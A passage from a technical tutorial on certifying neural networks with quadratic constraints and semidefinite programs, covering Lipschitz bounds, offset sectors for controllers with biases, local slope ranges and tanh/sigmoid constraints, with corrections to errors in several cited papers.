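[  0   0   1   0 ]
```

The block from the false certificate also appears here, but it multiplies only the input differences. In a layer of n neurons, each pair has its own nonnegative multiplier, so there are n(n − 1)/2 multipliers and no copositivity conditions.

The inequality is not a combination of slope constraints. When Δv₁ = Δv₂ = t, its only remaining term is 2Δw₁Δw₂. Subtracting slope constraints with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ adds the terms −λ₁tΔw₁ and −λ₂tΔw₂. There is no t² term to balance them, so the result can be nonnegative everywhere only if both multipliers are zero. That leaves 2Δw₁Δw₂, which can be negative when the two outputs are free variables.

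The factor 2 can in fact be raised to 4. When the signs differ, the left-hand side is then at least

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 4Δv₁Δv₂ = (Δv₁ + Δv₂)²,

which is still nonnegative. Equality occurs for Δv = (1, −1) and Δw = (1, −1), so 4 is the largest possible factor. The published version is the average of the stronger one and the trivially true (Δv₁ − Δv₂)² ≥ 0.

In the 60-degree network, adding the inequality with factor 2 leaves the LipSDP bound at ρ = 9/8, but adding it with factor 4 lowers the bound. Multipliers of 1/5 on the new inequality and 12/5 on each Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) give ρ = 11/10, and the best multipliers give about 1.089. The Lipschitz bound √ρ then falls from 1.061 to about 1.044, still above the true value of 1.

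### The published example

Vahedi Noori and colleagues compare the sets on a network with three inputs, a first hidden layer of two ReLUs, a second hidden layer of one ReLU, and two outputs. They estimate a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant by sampling ten million pairs of inputs.

| Constraints used | Lipschitz bound | Solve time |
|---|---|---|
| Slope constraints (LipSDP) | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
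| Slope constraints and the new family | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete incremental set | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |
| Sampled lower bound | 1.1817 | |

The product of the weight norms would be about 2.53. The complete set has 64 conditions on matrices of size 6. The copositivity test is no longer exact at that size, but the result agrees with the sampled value to all printed digits.

A direct calculation confirms that value. With all three ReLUs on, the network multiplies its input by the product of the weight matrices, whose norm is 1.1817, and no other on-off pattern gives a larger norm. The first layer's two weight vectors point in different directions, so for any biases some region of inputs turns all three ReLUs on, and the Lipschitz constant is 1.1817.

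Apart from scale, the network is almost the same as the 60-degree example. The first layer's two weight vectors, once multiplied by the weights that follow them, have lengths 0.799 and 0.800 and meet at 60.0 degrees. The single ReLU and the output weights then multiply the result by at most 1.476. The product 0.8 × 1.061 × 1.476 matches the LipSDP bound of about 1.253, which is about 6 per cent above the true Lipschitz constant.

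The loss in this example is therefore small, while solve time already increases 12-fold with three neurons. Vahedi Noori and colleagues call the example academic and suggest using the complete set mainly as a source of families that take less computation. The factor of 4 above is one such improvement.

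## Networks with biases: sectors centred away from zero

Biases cancel in Lipschitz certificates, and verification over a set of inputs handles them through the constant entry 1. Stability proofs need more care because they concern a particular point, the equilibrium x* where a machine and its neural controller come to rest.

At the equilibrium, each neuron has a resting pre-activation v*, which is rarely zero in a network with biases. This is so even if the state and the control signal both rest at zero. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, build the controller

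u = 1 − max(0, 1.5x + 1) + max(0, 1.5x − 1),

which equals −1.5x, clipped to stay between −1 and 1. At x = 0 the output is 0, but the two neurons rest at v* = 1 and v* = −1. ReLUs without biases could not do this job, because the output of such a network scales with its input and never levels off.

### Why a sector at the origin fails

Take a machine with one state variable and a controller with one tanh neuron:

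x⁺ = 0.5x − 1.6·(tanh(x + 1) − tanh(1)),

where x⁺ is the next state. The equilibrium is x* = 0, and the neuron rests at v* = 1 with output w* ≈ 0.762. The sector [0, 1] at the origin allows any output from 0 to 1 when v = 1, so from x = 0 it allows any next state between about −0.381 and 1.219. A stability proof based on this sector would have to hold for all these outputs, yet most of them push the system away from its equilibrium. No such proof exists, however clever the method.

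In the S-procedure, the multiplier is forced to zero. With x² as the measure of distance from equilibrium, the certificate requires

x² − (x⁺)² − λ·w(v − w) ≥ 0 for all x and w.

At the equilibrium the first two terms vanish and w(v − w) ≈ 0.182, so λ must be 0. By the same argument, a constant multiplier on any inequality constraint can be positive only if the inequality holds with equality at the equilibrium.

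One way to avoid sectors centred away from zero is to train the network without biases. Yin and colleagues did this for their inverted pendulum controller, which has two layers of 32 tanh neurons, and the controllers of Junnarkar and colleagues have no biases either. However, a tanh network without biases satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so it must respond to equal deviations to the left and right with equal and opposite outputs.

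*Imitation Learning with Safety and L² Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues, 2025) starts from a network with biases and drops the bias column by referring to an equilibrium, but its sectors still pass through the origin. This is valid if every neuron is zero at that equilibrium. Otherwise the proof has a gap, because the variables are deviations from the equilibrium values and the sectors have to be centred there too.

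### The offset sector

Let d = v − v* and e = w − w* be the deviations of a neuron's input and output from their resting values. The function φ satisfies the offset sector [α, β] around (v*, φ(v*)) if

(e − αd)(βd − e) ≥ 0

for every v in a given interval that contains v*. This is the definition of Yin and colleagues. If the interval is the whole line, the sector is global. Its two boundary lines cross at (v*, φ(v*)), so at d = 0 the inequality forces e = 0, and the equilibrium stays at rest.

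An activation that is slope-restricted on [α, β] also satisfies the global offset sector [α, β] around every v*, as shown earlier, so even the sigmoid has an offset sector, [0, ¼]. A definition in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) covers both properties. It applies a quadratic constraint to pairs of inputs, one from a set X and the other from a set Y. The constraint is an offset sector if Y contains only v*, and a slope restriction on X if Y = X.

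The biases cancel in deviations from equilibrium, just as they cancel in the difference between two runs, so for a linear machine the stability condition is the same matrix inequality as for a network without biases. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that if the inequality holds with global slope bounds, it certifies the stability of any equilibrium of the controller with biases.

### ReLU resting at 1

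For ReLU at v* = 1, the resting output is also 1, and the centred function is

e = max(0, 1 + d) − 1 = max(−1, d).

After centring, complementarity no longer holds in its original form. At d = −2 the output deviation is e = −1, so e(d − e) = (−1)(−1) = 1 rather than 0, and the condition e ≥ 0 also fails. The exact description in the new variables is e ≥ −1, e ≥ d and (e + 1)(d − e) = 0, which again contains constants.

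The ratio e/d is 1 for d ≥ −1 and 1/|d| below that. Its range gives the sector:

| Deviations allowed | Pre-activations | Offset sector |
|---|---|---|
| all d | all v | [0, 1] |
| d ≥ −2 | v ≥ −1 | [0.5, 1] |
| d ≥ −1 | v ≥ 0 | [1, 1], the line e = d |

On v ≥ −1, the sector centred at the origin is still [0, 1]. The offset sector excludes slopes below 0.5, including the slope 0 of a neuron whose output does not change. The last row has no uncertainty because the neuron never switches off. If every neuron that is on at rest stays on and every neuron that is off stays off, the controller is exactly linear in the deviations.

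The clipped controller shows how offset sectors lose precision when there are two neurons. Calafiore and El Ghaoui apply it to the unstable machine x⁺ = 1.5x + u. Both neurons have d = 1.5x, and u = −e₁ + e₂. If |x| ≤ r for some r above ⅔, the neuron resting at 1 lies in the sector [2/(3r), 1], and the one resting at −1 lies in [0, 1 − 2/(3r)]. The two sectors allow x⁺ to be as large as (3 − 2/r)·x. For r = 0.8 the factor is 0.5, so the state shrinks at every step. At r = 1 the factor reaches 1, so these two sectors alone cannot prove convergence for r ≥ 1.

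The true system returns to zero from every |x| < 2. The sectors lose half of this range because they allow both neurons to bend at the same input, although one bends only for negative x and the other only for positive x. A single sector for the clipped function, [2/(3r), 1], gives the factor 1.5 − 1/r, which is below 1 for every r < 2.

### Tanh resting at 1

For tanh at v* = 1, the ratio e/d is the slope of the chord from (1, 0.762) to another point of the graph. It approaches 0 as d goes to plus or minus infinity. Its largest value is about 0.816, reached when the chord is tangent to the curve at v ≈ −0.458, so the global offset sector is about [0, 0.82]. The upper bound is below 1 because tanh has slope 1 only at the origin. At v* = 2 the sector narrows further, to about [0, 0.58].

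Yin and colleagues use β = 1 in their tanh formula and remark that the upper slope can be tightened. In the example with one state variable, this decides whether a proof exists. In deviations, the system is x⁺ = 0.5x − 1.6e with d = x. Slope 1 would give x⁺ = −1.1x, which grows, so the sector [0, 1] cannot prove stability. With β = 0.82 the proof is one line:

x² − (x⁺)² = 4e(0.82x − e) + (1.2e − 0.7x)² + 0.26x².

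All three terms are nonnegative, so (x⁺)² ≤ 0.74x², and the state shrinks by at least 14 per cent at every step, from any starting point.

Changing only the biases so that the neuron rests at 0 gives the system x⁺ = 0.5x − 1.6·tanh(x). Near zero, x⁺ ≈ −1.1x, so this system is unstable. A test that uses only the weights and the slope range [0, 1] gives the same answer for both systems, so it must also reject the stable one.

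Later work on neural controllers still uses offset sectors. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* (2025) gives each neuron a local sector around its own resting input, on the grounds that global sectors are too conservative for verifying stability.

### Keeping the constant entry instead

The alternative to centring is to keep v, w and the constant entry 1 and leave the biases in the matrix, as Fazlyab and colleagues do for verification. For stability, the constraints also have to hold with equality at the equilibrium. An offset sector can do this when written out with its constants. For ReLU at v* = 1 and the sector [0, 1] it is (w − 1)(v − w) ≥ 0, or, doubled,

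```
             [  0   1  -1 ] [ v ]
[ v  w  1 ]  [  1  -2   1 ] [ w ]   ≥   0
             [ -1   1   0 ] [ 1 ]
```

The three exact ReLU conditions already contain this inequality, since

w(v − w) + (w − v) = (w − 1)(v − w) = e(d − e).

With constant multipliers, the ReLU constraints give nothing beyond the centred sector [0, 1]. Their general weighted sum is λw(v − w) + ν(w − v) + ηw. This sum must vanish at the equilibrium, where v = w = 1, so η = 0. Writing d = v − 1 and e = w − 1, the remainder is λe(d − e) + (λ − ν)(d − e). Near the equilibrium the second term outweighs every quadratic term and can take either sign, so ν must equal λ. Since ν cannot be negative, the complementarity multiplier λ can no longer be negative either, and the remaining term λe(d − e) is the centred sector constraint.

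Keeping the constant therefore gives the same proof for this neuron, but with three multipliers per ReLU instead of one and an extra row and column in the matrix. The matrix can also never be strictly definite, because its quadratic form is zero at the equilibrium. This is awkward for interior-point solvers, which work best when a strictly definite solution exists.

The same rule applies to bounds on the state. For example, the left-hand side of (x + 1)(1 − x) ≥ 0 is strictly positive at x* = 0, so the constraint's constant multiplier must be zero. Local information must be expressed through constraints that hold with equality at the equilibrium, such as a narrower offset sector.

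Polynomial multipliers avoid this restriction, since a polynomial can be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, use them with the exact ReLU conditions and leave the biases in the equations. They proved global stability for a spring with cubic stiffness and a controller of four ReLU neurons, using a distance measure of degree four. The sum-of-squares programs grow quickly, and the one for the discrete-time version of this small example was already too large to verify global stability.

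For tanh, Newton and Papachristodoulou use sectors through the origin and assume "without loss of generality" that the equilibrium state is zero. Shifting the state moves x* to zero, but the biases change to compensate and every v* stays the same. Their tanh constraints therefore need recentring unless every v* is zero.

### When the resting point is unknown or moves

For a linear system with a neural network controller f, x⁺ = Ax + Bf(x), finding v* requires solving x* = Ax* + Bf(x*). The solution is rarely the designer's intended target. Near an equilibrium where no neuron is at its kink, a ReLU controller is a linear feedback plus a constant. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) notes that the system converges to the intended point only if this constant is zero, which is not the case in general. For instance, x⁺ = 1.2x + u with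 u = −0.9x + 0.02 settles at x ≈ 0.029 instead of 0, so a certificate centred at 0 would be false.

Global slope bounds avoid the problem because the matrix inequality contains neither the biases nor v*. If the inequality holds, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. The system then has exactly one equilibrium, whatever the biases, and every trajectory converges to it. But the inequality must cover the worst possible v*, so it fails for the stable tanh system above.

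If v* is known to lie in an interval, a single sector can cover every value in it. For tanh with v* between 1 and 2, the sector [0, 0.82] is enough. The sector for ReLU is more sensitive to v* near the kink. If v ≥ −1, the lower slope is 0.5 at v* = 1, ⅓ at v* = 0.5 and 0.09 at v* = 0.1. If v* can be negative, the lower slope is 0.

In setpoint tracking the equilibrium moves by design, because an operator keeps choosing new target values r for the machine's output. Pauli, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers*, add an integrator, a component that sums up the past tracking error and feeds it back. The machine can then rest only where the error is zero. For each r, the resting state follows from linear equations that do not involve the network, and one forward pass gives all the v*. Pauli and colleagues offer several tests:

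- The global test uses the slope range of the activation and covers every target at once.
- The test for a single target uses local offset sectors. A new target generally moves v*, so the sectors must be recomputed and the semidefinite program solved again.
- If the network receives only the error r − y, where y is the machine's output, its input at rest is always zero. Every v* then stays fixed, and one local test covers all targets. The network has to manage without the full state, though.
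- The test for a range of targets certifies combinations of starting state and target. The permitted starting states shrink as the target moves away from a nominal one.

The last test needs a stronger condition than the paper describes. Pauli and colleagues compute the local slopes for the nominal target and reuse them for the other targets. Suppose a tanh neuron rests at 0 for the nominal target and v stays within ±0.345. The offset sector around 0 then has lower slope 0.962. If another target moves the resting point to 0.3, the chord from there to 0.345 has slope 0.903, which is below 0.962. The lower slope must hold for every pair of points in the interval, so here it is the smallest derivative there, 0.890.

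Their example is a linearised inverted pendulum with ten tanh neurons. The global test failed. The local test took 1.14 seconds for one target and 0.5 seconds for a range, and they report guaranteed tracking for any target between −0.2 and 0.2. That guarantee depends on slopes that satisfy the stronger condition. In simulation, the system diverged when given a target of −1 directly, but stayed stable with a reference governor, which replaces the target with the closest one for which the current state is certified.

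They describe the method of Yin and colleagues, unlike their own, as limited to networks without biases. The pendulum example has this limitation, and the theorem for uncertain machines assumes an equilibrium at the origin. However, Yin and colleagues' theorem for linear machines uses offset sectors and allows a nonzero equilibrium.

Another option is to avoid v* by describing the system through its changes from one time step to the next, which are zero at every equilibrium. *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (2025) does this for recurrent networks, with a local condition that keeps the chord slope between a chosen λ and 1 while consecutive pre-activations stay in an interval around zero. Both ends of the chord can move, so the slope bound must hold for every pair of points in the interval. For tanh, λ = 0.5 requires |v| ≤ 0.881 and λ = 0.9 requires |v| ≤ 0.327. If a neuron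 settles at v = 1, λ can be at most about 0.42.

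## Global and local constraints

Several of the stability proofs above needed a sector narrower than [0, 1], and each narrower sector was valid only while the neuron's pre-activation v stayed in some interval. A constraint that holds only on such an interval is local. A global constraint holds for every real v, so an analyst can use it without knowing anything about the network's inputs. A local constraint follows the activation more closely, but the analyst must first find the interval and prove that v never leaves it.

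The difference can decide whether a proof exists. Consider the controlled machine

x⁺ = 1.5x − tanh(x).

As with the inverted pendulum, the global sector [0, 1] cannot prove stability, because it also contains the zero function. But if |x| ≤ 1.5, the ratio tanh(x)/x lies between 0.603 and 1. The next state is then between 0.5 and 0.897 times the present one, so the state converges to zero. The same argument works for any bound on |x| below about 1.915, but no further, because the machine has another equilibrium there.

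### Sorting ReLU neurons

Suppose a ReLU neuron's pre-activation satisfies l ≤ v ≤ u for every permitted input. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and w = v. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and w = 0. Otherwise l < 0 < u, and the neuron is undecided.

The weighted sum of the ReLU conditions is λw(v − w) + ν(w − v) + ηw, with ν and η nonnegative. For an always active neuron, w − v is zero, so ν may take either sign. For an always inactive neuron, w is zero, so η may take either sign.

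A sign can matter a good deal. Take w = max(0, x + 2) and f = w − x, with x in [−1, 1]. The pre-activation v = x + 2 runs from 1 to 3, so the neuron is always active and f = 2 everywhere. The global ReLU conditions and the range of x give only f ≤ 17/8:

17/8 − f = ⅛(v − 1)(3 − v) + ½w(v − w) + ⅛(2w − v − 2)².

No other choice of multipliers improves on this. Over the two pairs (v, w) ≈ (2.718, 2.359) and (0.782, 1.391) every condition holds on average, and f averages 17/8. Once we know that the neuron is active, the proof of f ≤ 2 is

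2 − f = v − w = −(w − v),

which uses ν = −1.

Fazlyab and colleagues' safety-verification paper extends this to pairs of neurons. The chord between the two neurons' points has slope exactly 1 if both are active and 0 if both are inactive. In either case the pair's slope constraint becomes an equation, so its multiplier may also be negative.

Khalife and colleagues take the simpler approach of first removing the neurons sorted as active or inactive. They delete each inactive neuron along with its weights and replace each active neuron's ReLU with the identity, which loses nothing.

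Anyone who implements the local ReLU lemma of Fazlyab and colleagues should correct one block of its matrix. The block that multiplies pairs of outputs reads Q₂₂ = −2T, where T couples different neurons. It should be

Q₂₂ = −2·diag(λ) − 2T,

as in their global lemma. Without the diagonal term, an undecided neuron contributes 2λvw instead of 2λw(v − w). For positive λ that is still a true inequality, though a weaker one. But the lemma allows λ to be negative, and then it asserts vw ≤ 0, so that a positive input could never produce a positive output. Their proof does include the missing term, which suggests a misprint.

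For an undecided neuron the sector remains [0, 1], however short the interval is, because it contains inputs of both signs. The bounds l and u add three constraints: (v − l)(u − v) ≥ 0 for the input, w(u − w) ≥ 0 for the output, and the upper side of the triangle from the ReLU section, w ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

Narrower intervals therefore still tighten the relaxation. At v = 0, where the true output is 0, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.5 on [−1, 1] but only up to 0.091 on [−0.1, 1].

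When we compare two runs of the network, local bounds help even less with an undecided neuron, because its chords can have any slope from 0 to 1, which is the global range. Hashemi and colleagues therefore sort neurons in the same way for incremental constraints, with slope range [1, 1] for active neurons and [0, 0] for inactive ones.

### Two different ranges for tanh

For a smooth activation φ, the local sector and local slope range narrow gradually as the input interval shrinks. The local sector contains the ratios φ(v)/v for v in the interval. The local slope range contains the slopes of all chords between points in the interval, and its limits are the smallest and largest derivatives there.

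For tanh on [1, 2], both the ratio tanh(v)/v and the derivative 1 − tanh²(v) decrease as v grows, so the ends of the interval give the limits:

| | At v = 2 | At v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio tanh(v)/v (sector) | 0.482 | 0.762 |
| Derivative 1 − tanh²(v) (slope range) | 0.071 | 0.420 |

For tanh on [1, 2], the range of the ratio tanh(x)/x does not overlap the range of chord slopes. The ratio is the slope of a chord from the origin, which spans the steep part of the curve between 0 and 1. A chord with both endpoints in [1, 2] covers only the part where tanh is levelling off.

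Swapping the two ranges therefore gives false constraints. If we took [0.071, 0.420] as the sector, the output at v = 1.5 could be at most 0.63, but tanh(1.5) is 0.905. If we took the sector as the slope range, every chord would have slope at least 0.482, but the chord from 1 to 2 has slope 0.202. A proof needs the sector if it concerns one evaluation and the slope range if it compares two.

For a general interval, let m be the largest value of |v| in it and n the smallest, with n = 0 if the interval contains zero. Then

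sector = [tanh(m)/m, tanh(n)/n],  slope range = [1 − tanh²(m), 1 − tanh²(n)],

where tanh(n)/n counts as 1 at n = 0. On [−1, 2], for instance, the sector is [0.482, 1] and the slope range is [0.071, 1].

Published versions of these formulas contain slips. For an interval on one side of zero, Fazlyab and colleagues give tanh(u)/u as the lower end of the sector and tanh(l)/l as the upper end. On [−2, −1] this makes the lower end 0.762 and the upper end 0.482, so the two are swapped. In the sector inequality the swap does no harm, because

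(w − αv)(βv − w) = −(w − αv)(w − βv)

stays the same when α and β change places. It would do harm in a program that uses α by itself as a lower bound on the ratio.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) contains a more serious error. It gives the upper slope for tanh as 1 − tanh²(min(|l|, |u|)), even if the interval contains zero. On [−1, 1] the lower and upper slopes then both equal 0.420, but the slope of tanh at 0 is 1, so a Lipschitz bound of 0.42 on that interval would be false. The formula for the ELU has a similar error, giving a as the lower slope on negative inputs, where the actual slope aeᵛ is smaller. The paper's general rule, which takes the smallest and largest derivative on the interval, is correct, and an implementation should use it.

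### Where the intervals come from

The cheapest method is interval propagation. If the outputs of one layer lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, then the pre-activations of the next layer lie within

Wc + b ± |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Passing the ends of each interval through the activation, if it never decreases, gives the next box.

These boxes ignore any connection between neurons. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let

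w₁ = max(0, 1 + x),  w₂ = max(0, 1 − x),  v = w₁ + w₂ − 1.

Both first-layer neurons are always active, so v = 1 for every x. Interval propagation uses only the bounds 0 ≤ w₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ w₂ ≤ 2, which give the interval [−1, 3] for v. It therefore classifies the neuron with input v as undecided, although that neuron is always active.

Hashemi and colleagues enclose each activation between two lines over its interval and use the lines to compute the next layer's intervals. However, they let the previous layer's pre-activations vary independently within their box, so the interval for this example is still [−1, 3]. Carrying linear bounds back to the input, as in α-CROWN, gives exactly 1 because the two occurrences of x cancel.

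Fazlyab and colleagues mention that linear programs can also provide intervals, and Khalife and colleagues combine linear and semidefinite programs. After each layer, they bound every neuron's output from above and below. They also bound the outputs in 25 other directions, which are combinations taken from the next layer's weight matrix. These bounds define a polytope, and linear programs over it give the next layer's intervals.

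On the ACAS Xu networks, the intervals were on average 39.3 per cent narrower than those of interval propagation at the fifth hidden layer and 61.9 per cent narrower at the sixth. The average width of the first output's interval fell from 128.2 with block constraints alone to 93.1. The solver time per direction rose from 0.03 seconds at the first layer to 14.2 seconds at the sixth. When Khalife and colleagues passed the intervals to α-CROWN, its output intervals shrank by about a third.

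### Staying inside the interval

For a classifier, the set of permitted inputs is fixed in advance. If the method for finding the intervals is sound, every pre-activation stays in its interval and the local constraints hold. An incremental constraint requires the pre-activations of both runs to stay in their intervals, so Hashemi and colleagues' theorem covers only pairs of inputs that both belong to the chosen set. Constraints verified only on a bounded range also require the pre-activations to stay in that range. Khalife and colleagues use tanh constraints verified on [−20, 20] and confirm by interval propagation that the pre-activations stay there.

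A controller is different because its output helps to determine its next input. Suppose an analyst computes local sectors for the states with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1, and suppose that inside this box the machine follows

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂,  x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂.

The quantity V = x₁² + 9x₂² then falls at every step that starts in the box, but this does not prove stability, because the state can leave the box while V falls. For example, the state moves from the corner (1, 1) to (2.5, 0.5), which is outside the box, as V falls from 10 to 8.5. The sectors may not hold there, so the analysis gives no guarantee about the next step.

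The proof holds for starting states with V ≤ 1. These states form an ellipse inside the box, and V never rises there, so the state cannot leave the ellipse.

Hashemi and colleagues apply this to an unstable machine with two state variables and a ReLU controller with two layers of 32 neurons. For a box of half-width ε, they look for a matrix P such that V = xᵀPx does not increase for any state in the box. The region V ≤ c extends to √(c·(P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ) along axis i. The largest region that fits into the box therefore has

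c = ε² / (largest diagonal entry of P⁻¹).

A larger box can contain a larger certified region, but it also widens the intervals and leaves more neurons undecided. A bisection search found a suitable P for ε up to about 0.669. The problem allows states up to 5 in each coordinate, so the certified region covers only a small part of the allowed states.

Fazlyab and colleagues studied the same machine with a different ReLU controller, without using V. They bounded the set of states that the machine can reach in one step from a box of half-width 0.65 and found that this set lies inside the box. The intervals therefore remain valid at every later step. This argument shows that the state stays in the box, but not that it converges.

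Biazetto and colleagues add the requirement to their semidefinite program. For each bound |Sx| ≤ s on the state, where S is a row vector, they require that the matrix

```
[ s   S ]
[ Sᵀ  P ]
```

have no negative eigenvalue, so that the region xᵀPx ≤ 1 respects the bound. The top left entry should be s². As printed, the condition keeps |Sx| below √s instead of s. For the bounds in their example, 2 and 40, it is merely stricter than necessary. For a bound below 1 it would accept regions that stick out: with s = 0.25, the state could reach 0.5.

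### Local Lipschitz bounds

If all inputs of interest lie in some region, LipSDP can use each neuron's local slope range in place of the global one. For example, when x is in [0, 0.5], the tanh network from the discussion of coupled multipliers, f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5, has pre-activations in [1, 1.5] and [−1, −0.5]. The two neurons' slopes then lie in [0.181, 0.420] and [0.420, 0.786], so the slope of f, which is their difference, lies between −0.606 and 0. With a single input, the semidefinite program adds no further looseness to this bound.

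| Region | Bound from global slopes | Bound from local slopes | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | 1 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| [−3, 3] | 1 | 0.999 | 0.934 |

On the largest region, almost all of the gain is lost because each neuron's interval contains both the steep and the flat part of tanh. Splitting the region recovers some of the gain. The segment between two inputs crosses the pieces one after another, so the largest of the pieces' bounds is valid for the whole region. Splitting [−3, 3] into twelve pieces of length 0.5 lowers the bound from 0.999 to 0.973.

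Large regions are generally difficult for methods of this kind. According to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), bound propagation becomes uninformative when the domain is large, whereas for sufficiently small radii the local constant can be computed in polynomial time to any accuracy. On random tanh networks, Hashemi and colleagues observed that the local bound grew toward the global one as the input set expanded.

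A narrower slope range can never make the optimal LipSDP bound worse. Xu and Sivaranjani prove this in general, and one case shows why:

Δw(Δv − Δw) = (Δw − ¼Δv)(¾Δv − Δw) + (3/16)(Δv)².

The left-hand side is the constraint for [0, 1], and the first term on the right is the constraint for [¼, ¾]. Any proof that uses the wide range therefore also works with the narrow one, with a nonnegative term left over.

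Turning a local bound into a guarantee for a classifier involves a circle. The bound L(ε) holds only for changes of size up to ε, but the size of change that the classifier can tolerate depends on L(ε). Hashemi and colleagues solve this by bisection. Their example is a ReLU network with three hidden layers, which classifies handwritten digits of 784 pixels and had been trained for robustness. For one image, the output could move a distance of 11.14 before the label changed. A change of at most ε in every pixel has length at most 28ε, because 28 is the square root of 784. They therefore looked for the ε at which

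28·L(ε)·ε = 11.14.

The solution was ε ≈ 0.0589, with a local Lipschitz bound of 6.75. The global bound for the same network was 14.38, which guarantees only ε ≈ 0.0277. Using local slopes slightly more than doubled the certified ε, though this result is for a single image and a small network.

This approach is still looser than necessary, because the slope range covers all pairs in the region, and a guarantee for one image needs only the pairs that include that image. For a tanh neuron that has v = 1 at the image and stays in [0, 2] over the region, the slope range is [0.071, 1], while the offset sector around v = 1 is [0.202, 0.762].

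The method of Xu and Sivaranjani computes intervals and Lipschitz bounds together, one layer at a time. Given a ball of inputs, it bounds the Lipschitz constant from the input to each neuron of the current layer. Each neuron's pre-activation v then differs from its value at the centre of the ball by at most the radius times this bound. If the value at the centre is 1, the bound is 2 and the radius is 0.25, then v lies in [0.5, 1.5], and a tanh neuron has slopes in [0.181, 0.786]. The method uses these slope ranges to compute the bounds for the next layer.

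Each layer requires only a small semidefinite program, so computation grows linearly with depth. But the method chooses each layer's multipliers using only the next weight matrix, and the final bound may not equal the optimum of the full program. The fastest variant replaces the semidefinite programs with a formula that requires one end of every slope range to be zero, so it widens [0.181, 0.786] to [0, 0.786]. It also widens the range of an always-active ReLU neuron from [1, 1] back to [0, 1], so knowing that the neuron is active does not tighten this variant's bound.

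Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. On small regions, their bounds came close to the norm of the network's derivative at the centre. No valid bound for the region can be smaller than that norm, so these bounds can't be tightened much further.

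## Sigmoid, tanh and other bounded activations

A local sector bounds tanh tightly when the neuron's interval is short, but on a wide interval it is little tighter than the global sector. Three quadratic conditions describe ReLU exactly on any interval. No finite list of quadratic inequalities can describe tanh or the sigmoid exactly, so a more accurate description needs more multipliers in the semidefinite program.

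The obstacle to describing tanh exactly with quadratic constraints is that it satisfies no polynomial equation. Fazlyab and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to sigmoid and tanh not lying on the boundary of any sector, as ReLU does. But the hard saturation function, which clips its input to [−1, 1], lies on no sector's boundary either, and three quadratic inequalities describe it exactly.

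To see why this matters, suppose that finitely many inequalities qᵢ(v, w) ≥ 0 allowed only points of the tanh graph on some bounded interval. At each point of the graph, at least one qᵢ would have to be zero, because if all of them were positive there, they would also be positive at nearby points off the graph. The graph has infinitely many points and the list is finite, so a single qᵢ would be zero at infinitely many of them. Since tanh is analytic (near every point it equals a power series), that qᵢ would then be zero along the whole graph:

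av² + bvw + cw² + dv + ew + f = 0, with w = tanh(v), for all real v.

For large positive v, w is almost exactly 1, so a = 0, b + d = 0 and c + e + f = 0. For large negative v, w is almost −1, so d − b = 0 and c − e + f = 0. This leaves c(w² − 1) = 0, so c = 0 and every coefficient of the supposed constraint is zero.

### The sigmoid is a rescaled tanh

The sigmoid needs no theory of its own, because

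σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) = ½ + ½·tanh(v/2).

Any sigmoid network is therefore a tanh network with different weights. Halve each weight that leaves a sigmoid neuron, and add the halved weight to the bias of the neuron or output that it leads to. Then halve all the weights and biases that enter a sigmoid neuron. In the same way, every constraint for tanh becomes one for the sigmoid when v/2 replaces v and 2w − 1 replaces w. The tanh sector w(v − w) ≥ 0 turns into a multiple of

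(w − ½)(¼v + ½ − w) ≥ 0,

which is the sector through (0, ½) from the section on sector bounds. It is exactly as conservative as the sector [0, 1] is for tanh.

The two halvings also explain the sigmoid's slope range of [0, ¼], which Pauli and colleagues use. Fazlyab and colleagues list the looser [0, 1] in both their safety-verification paper and their LipSDP paper, which makes the Lipschitz bound 4 times larger for every hidden layer. Dividing each Δw by the upper slope β turns the constraint Δw(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0 into the one for [0, 1] and leaves a factor β in the next weight matrix, so with L hidden layers the bound is βᴸ times the bound for β = 1.

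The network f(x) = σ(4σ(4x) − 2) has two hidden layers of one neuron each. Both neurons reach their maximum slope of ¼ at x = 0, so the slope of f there is 4 · ¼ · 4 · ¼ = 1. LipSDP gives a Lipschitz bound of 1, which is exact, with the slope range [0, ¼], and a bound of 16 with [0, 1]. For a classifier with three hidden layers, the wider range would shrink the guaranteed safe distance by a factor of 64.

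### One sector and a bound

The simplest global description of tanh combines the sector w(v − w) ≥ 0 with the fact that the output stays between −1 and 1. For any activation whose output lies between l and u, the second fact reads (w − l)(u − w) ≥ 0. Doubled, its matrix is

```
             [ 0    0     0   ] [ v ]
[ v  w  1 ]  [ 0   -2    l+u  ] [ w ]   ≥   0
             [ 0   l+u   -2lu ] [ 1 ]
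```

The constraint is 2(1 − w²) ≥ 0 for tanh and 2w(1 − w) ≥ 0 for the sigmoid. A layer has one such constraint per neuron, each with its own multiplier.

Boundedness helps only in problems about a set of inputs. In a stability proof, 1 − w² is strictly positive at the equilibrium, so its constant multiplier must be zero by the rule from the section on biases. In a Lipschitz certificate, the corresponding constraint is 4 − (Δw)² ≥ 0, and its multiplier must also be zero because the left side is strictly positive when the two runs coincide.

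Together, the sector and the bound keep the output from being too large. They do little to keep it from being too small, since the zero function satisfies both. Consider f(x) = x − tanh(x) for x in [−2, 2]. Its largest value is 2 − tanh(2) ≈ 1.036. The pair x = 2, w = 0 satisfies both constraints, so they cannot prove a bound below 2. The sector alone already proves 2:

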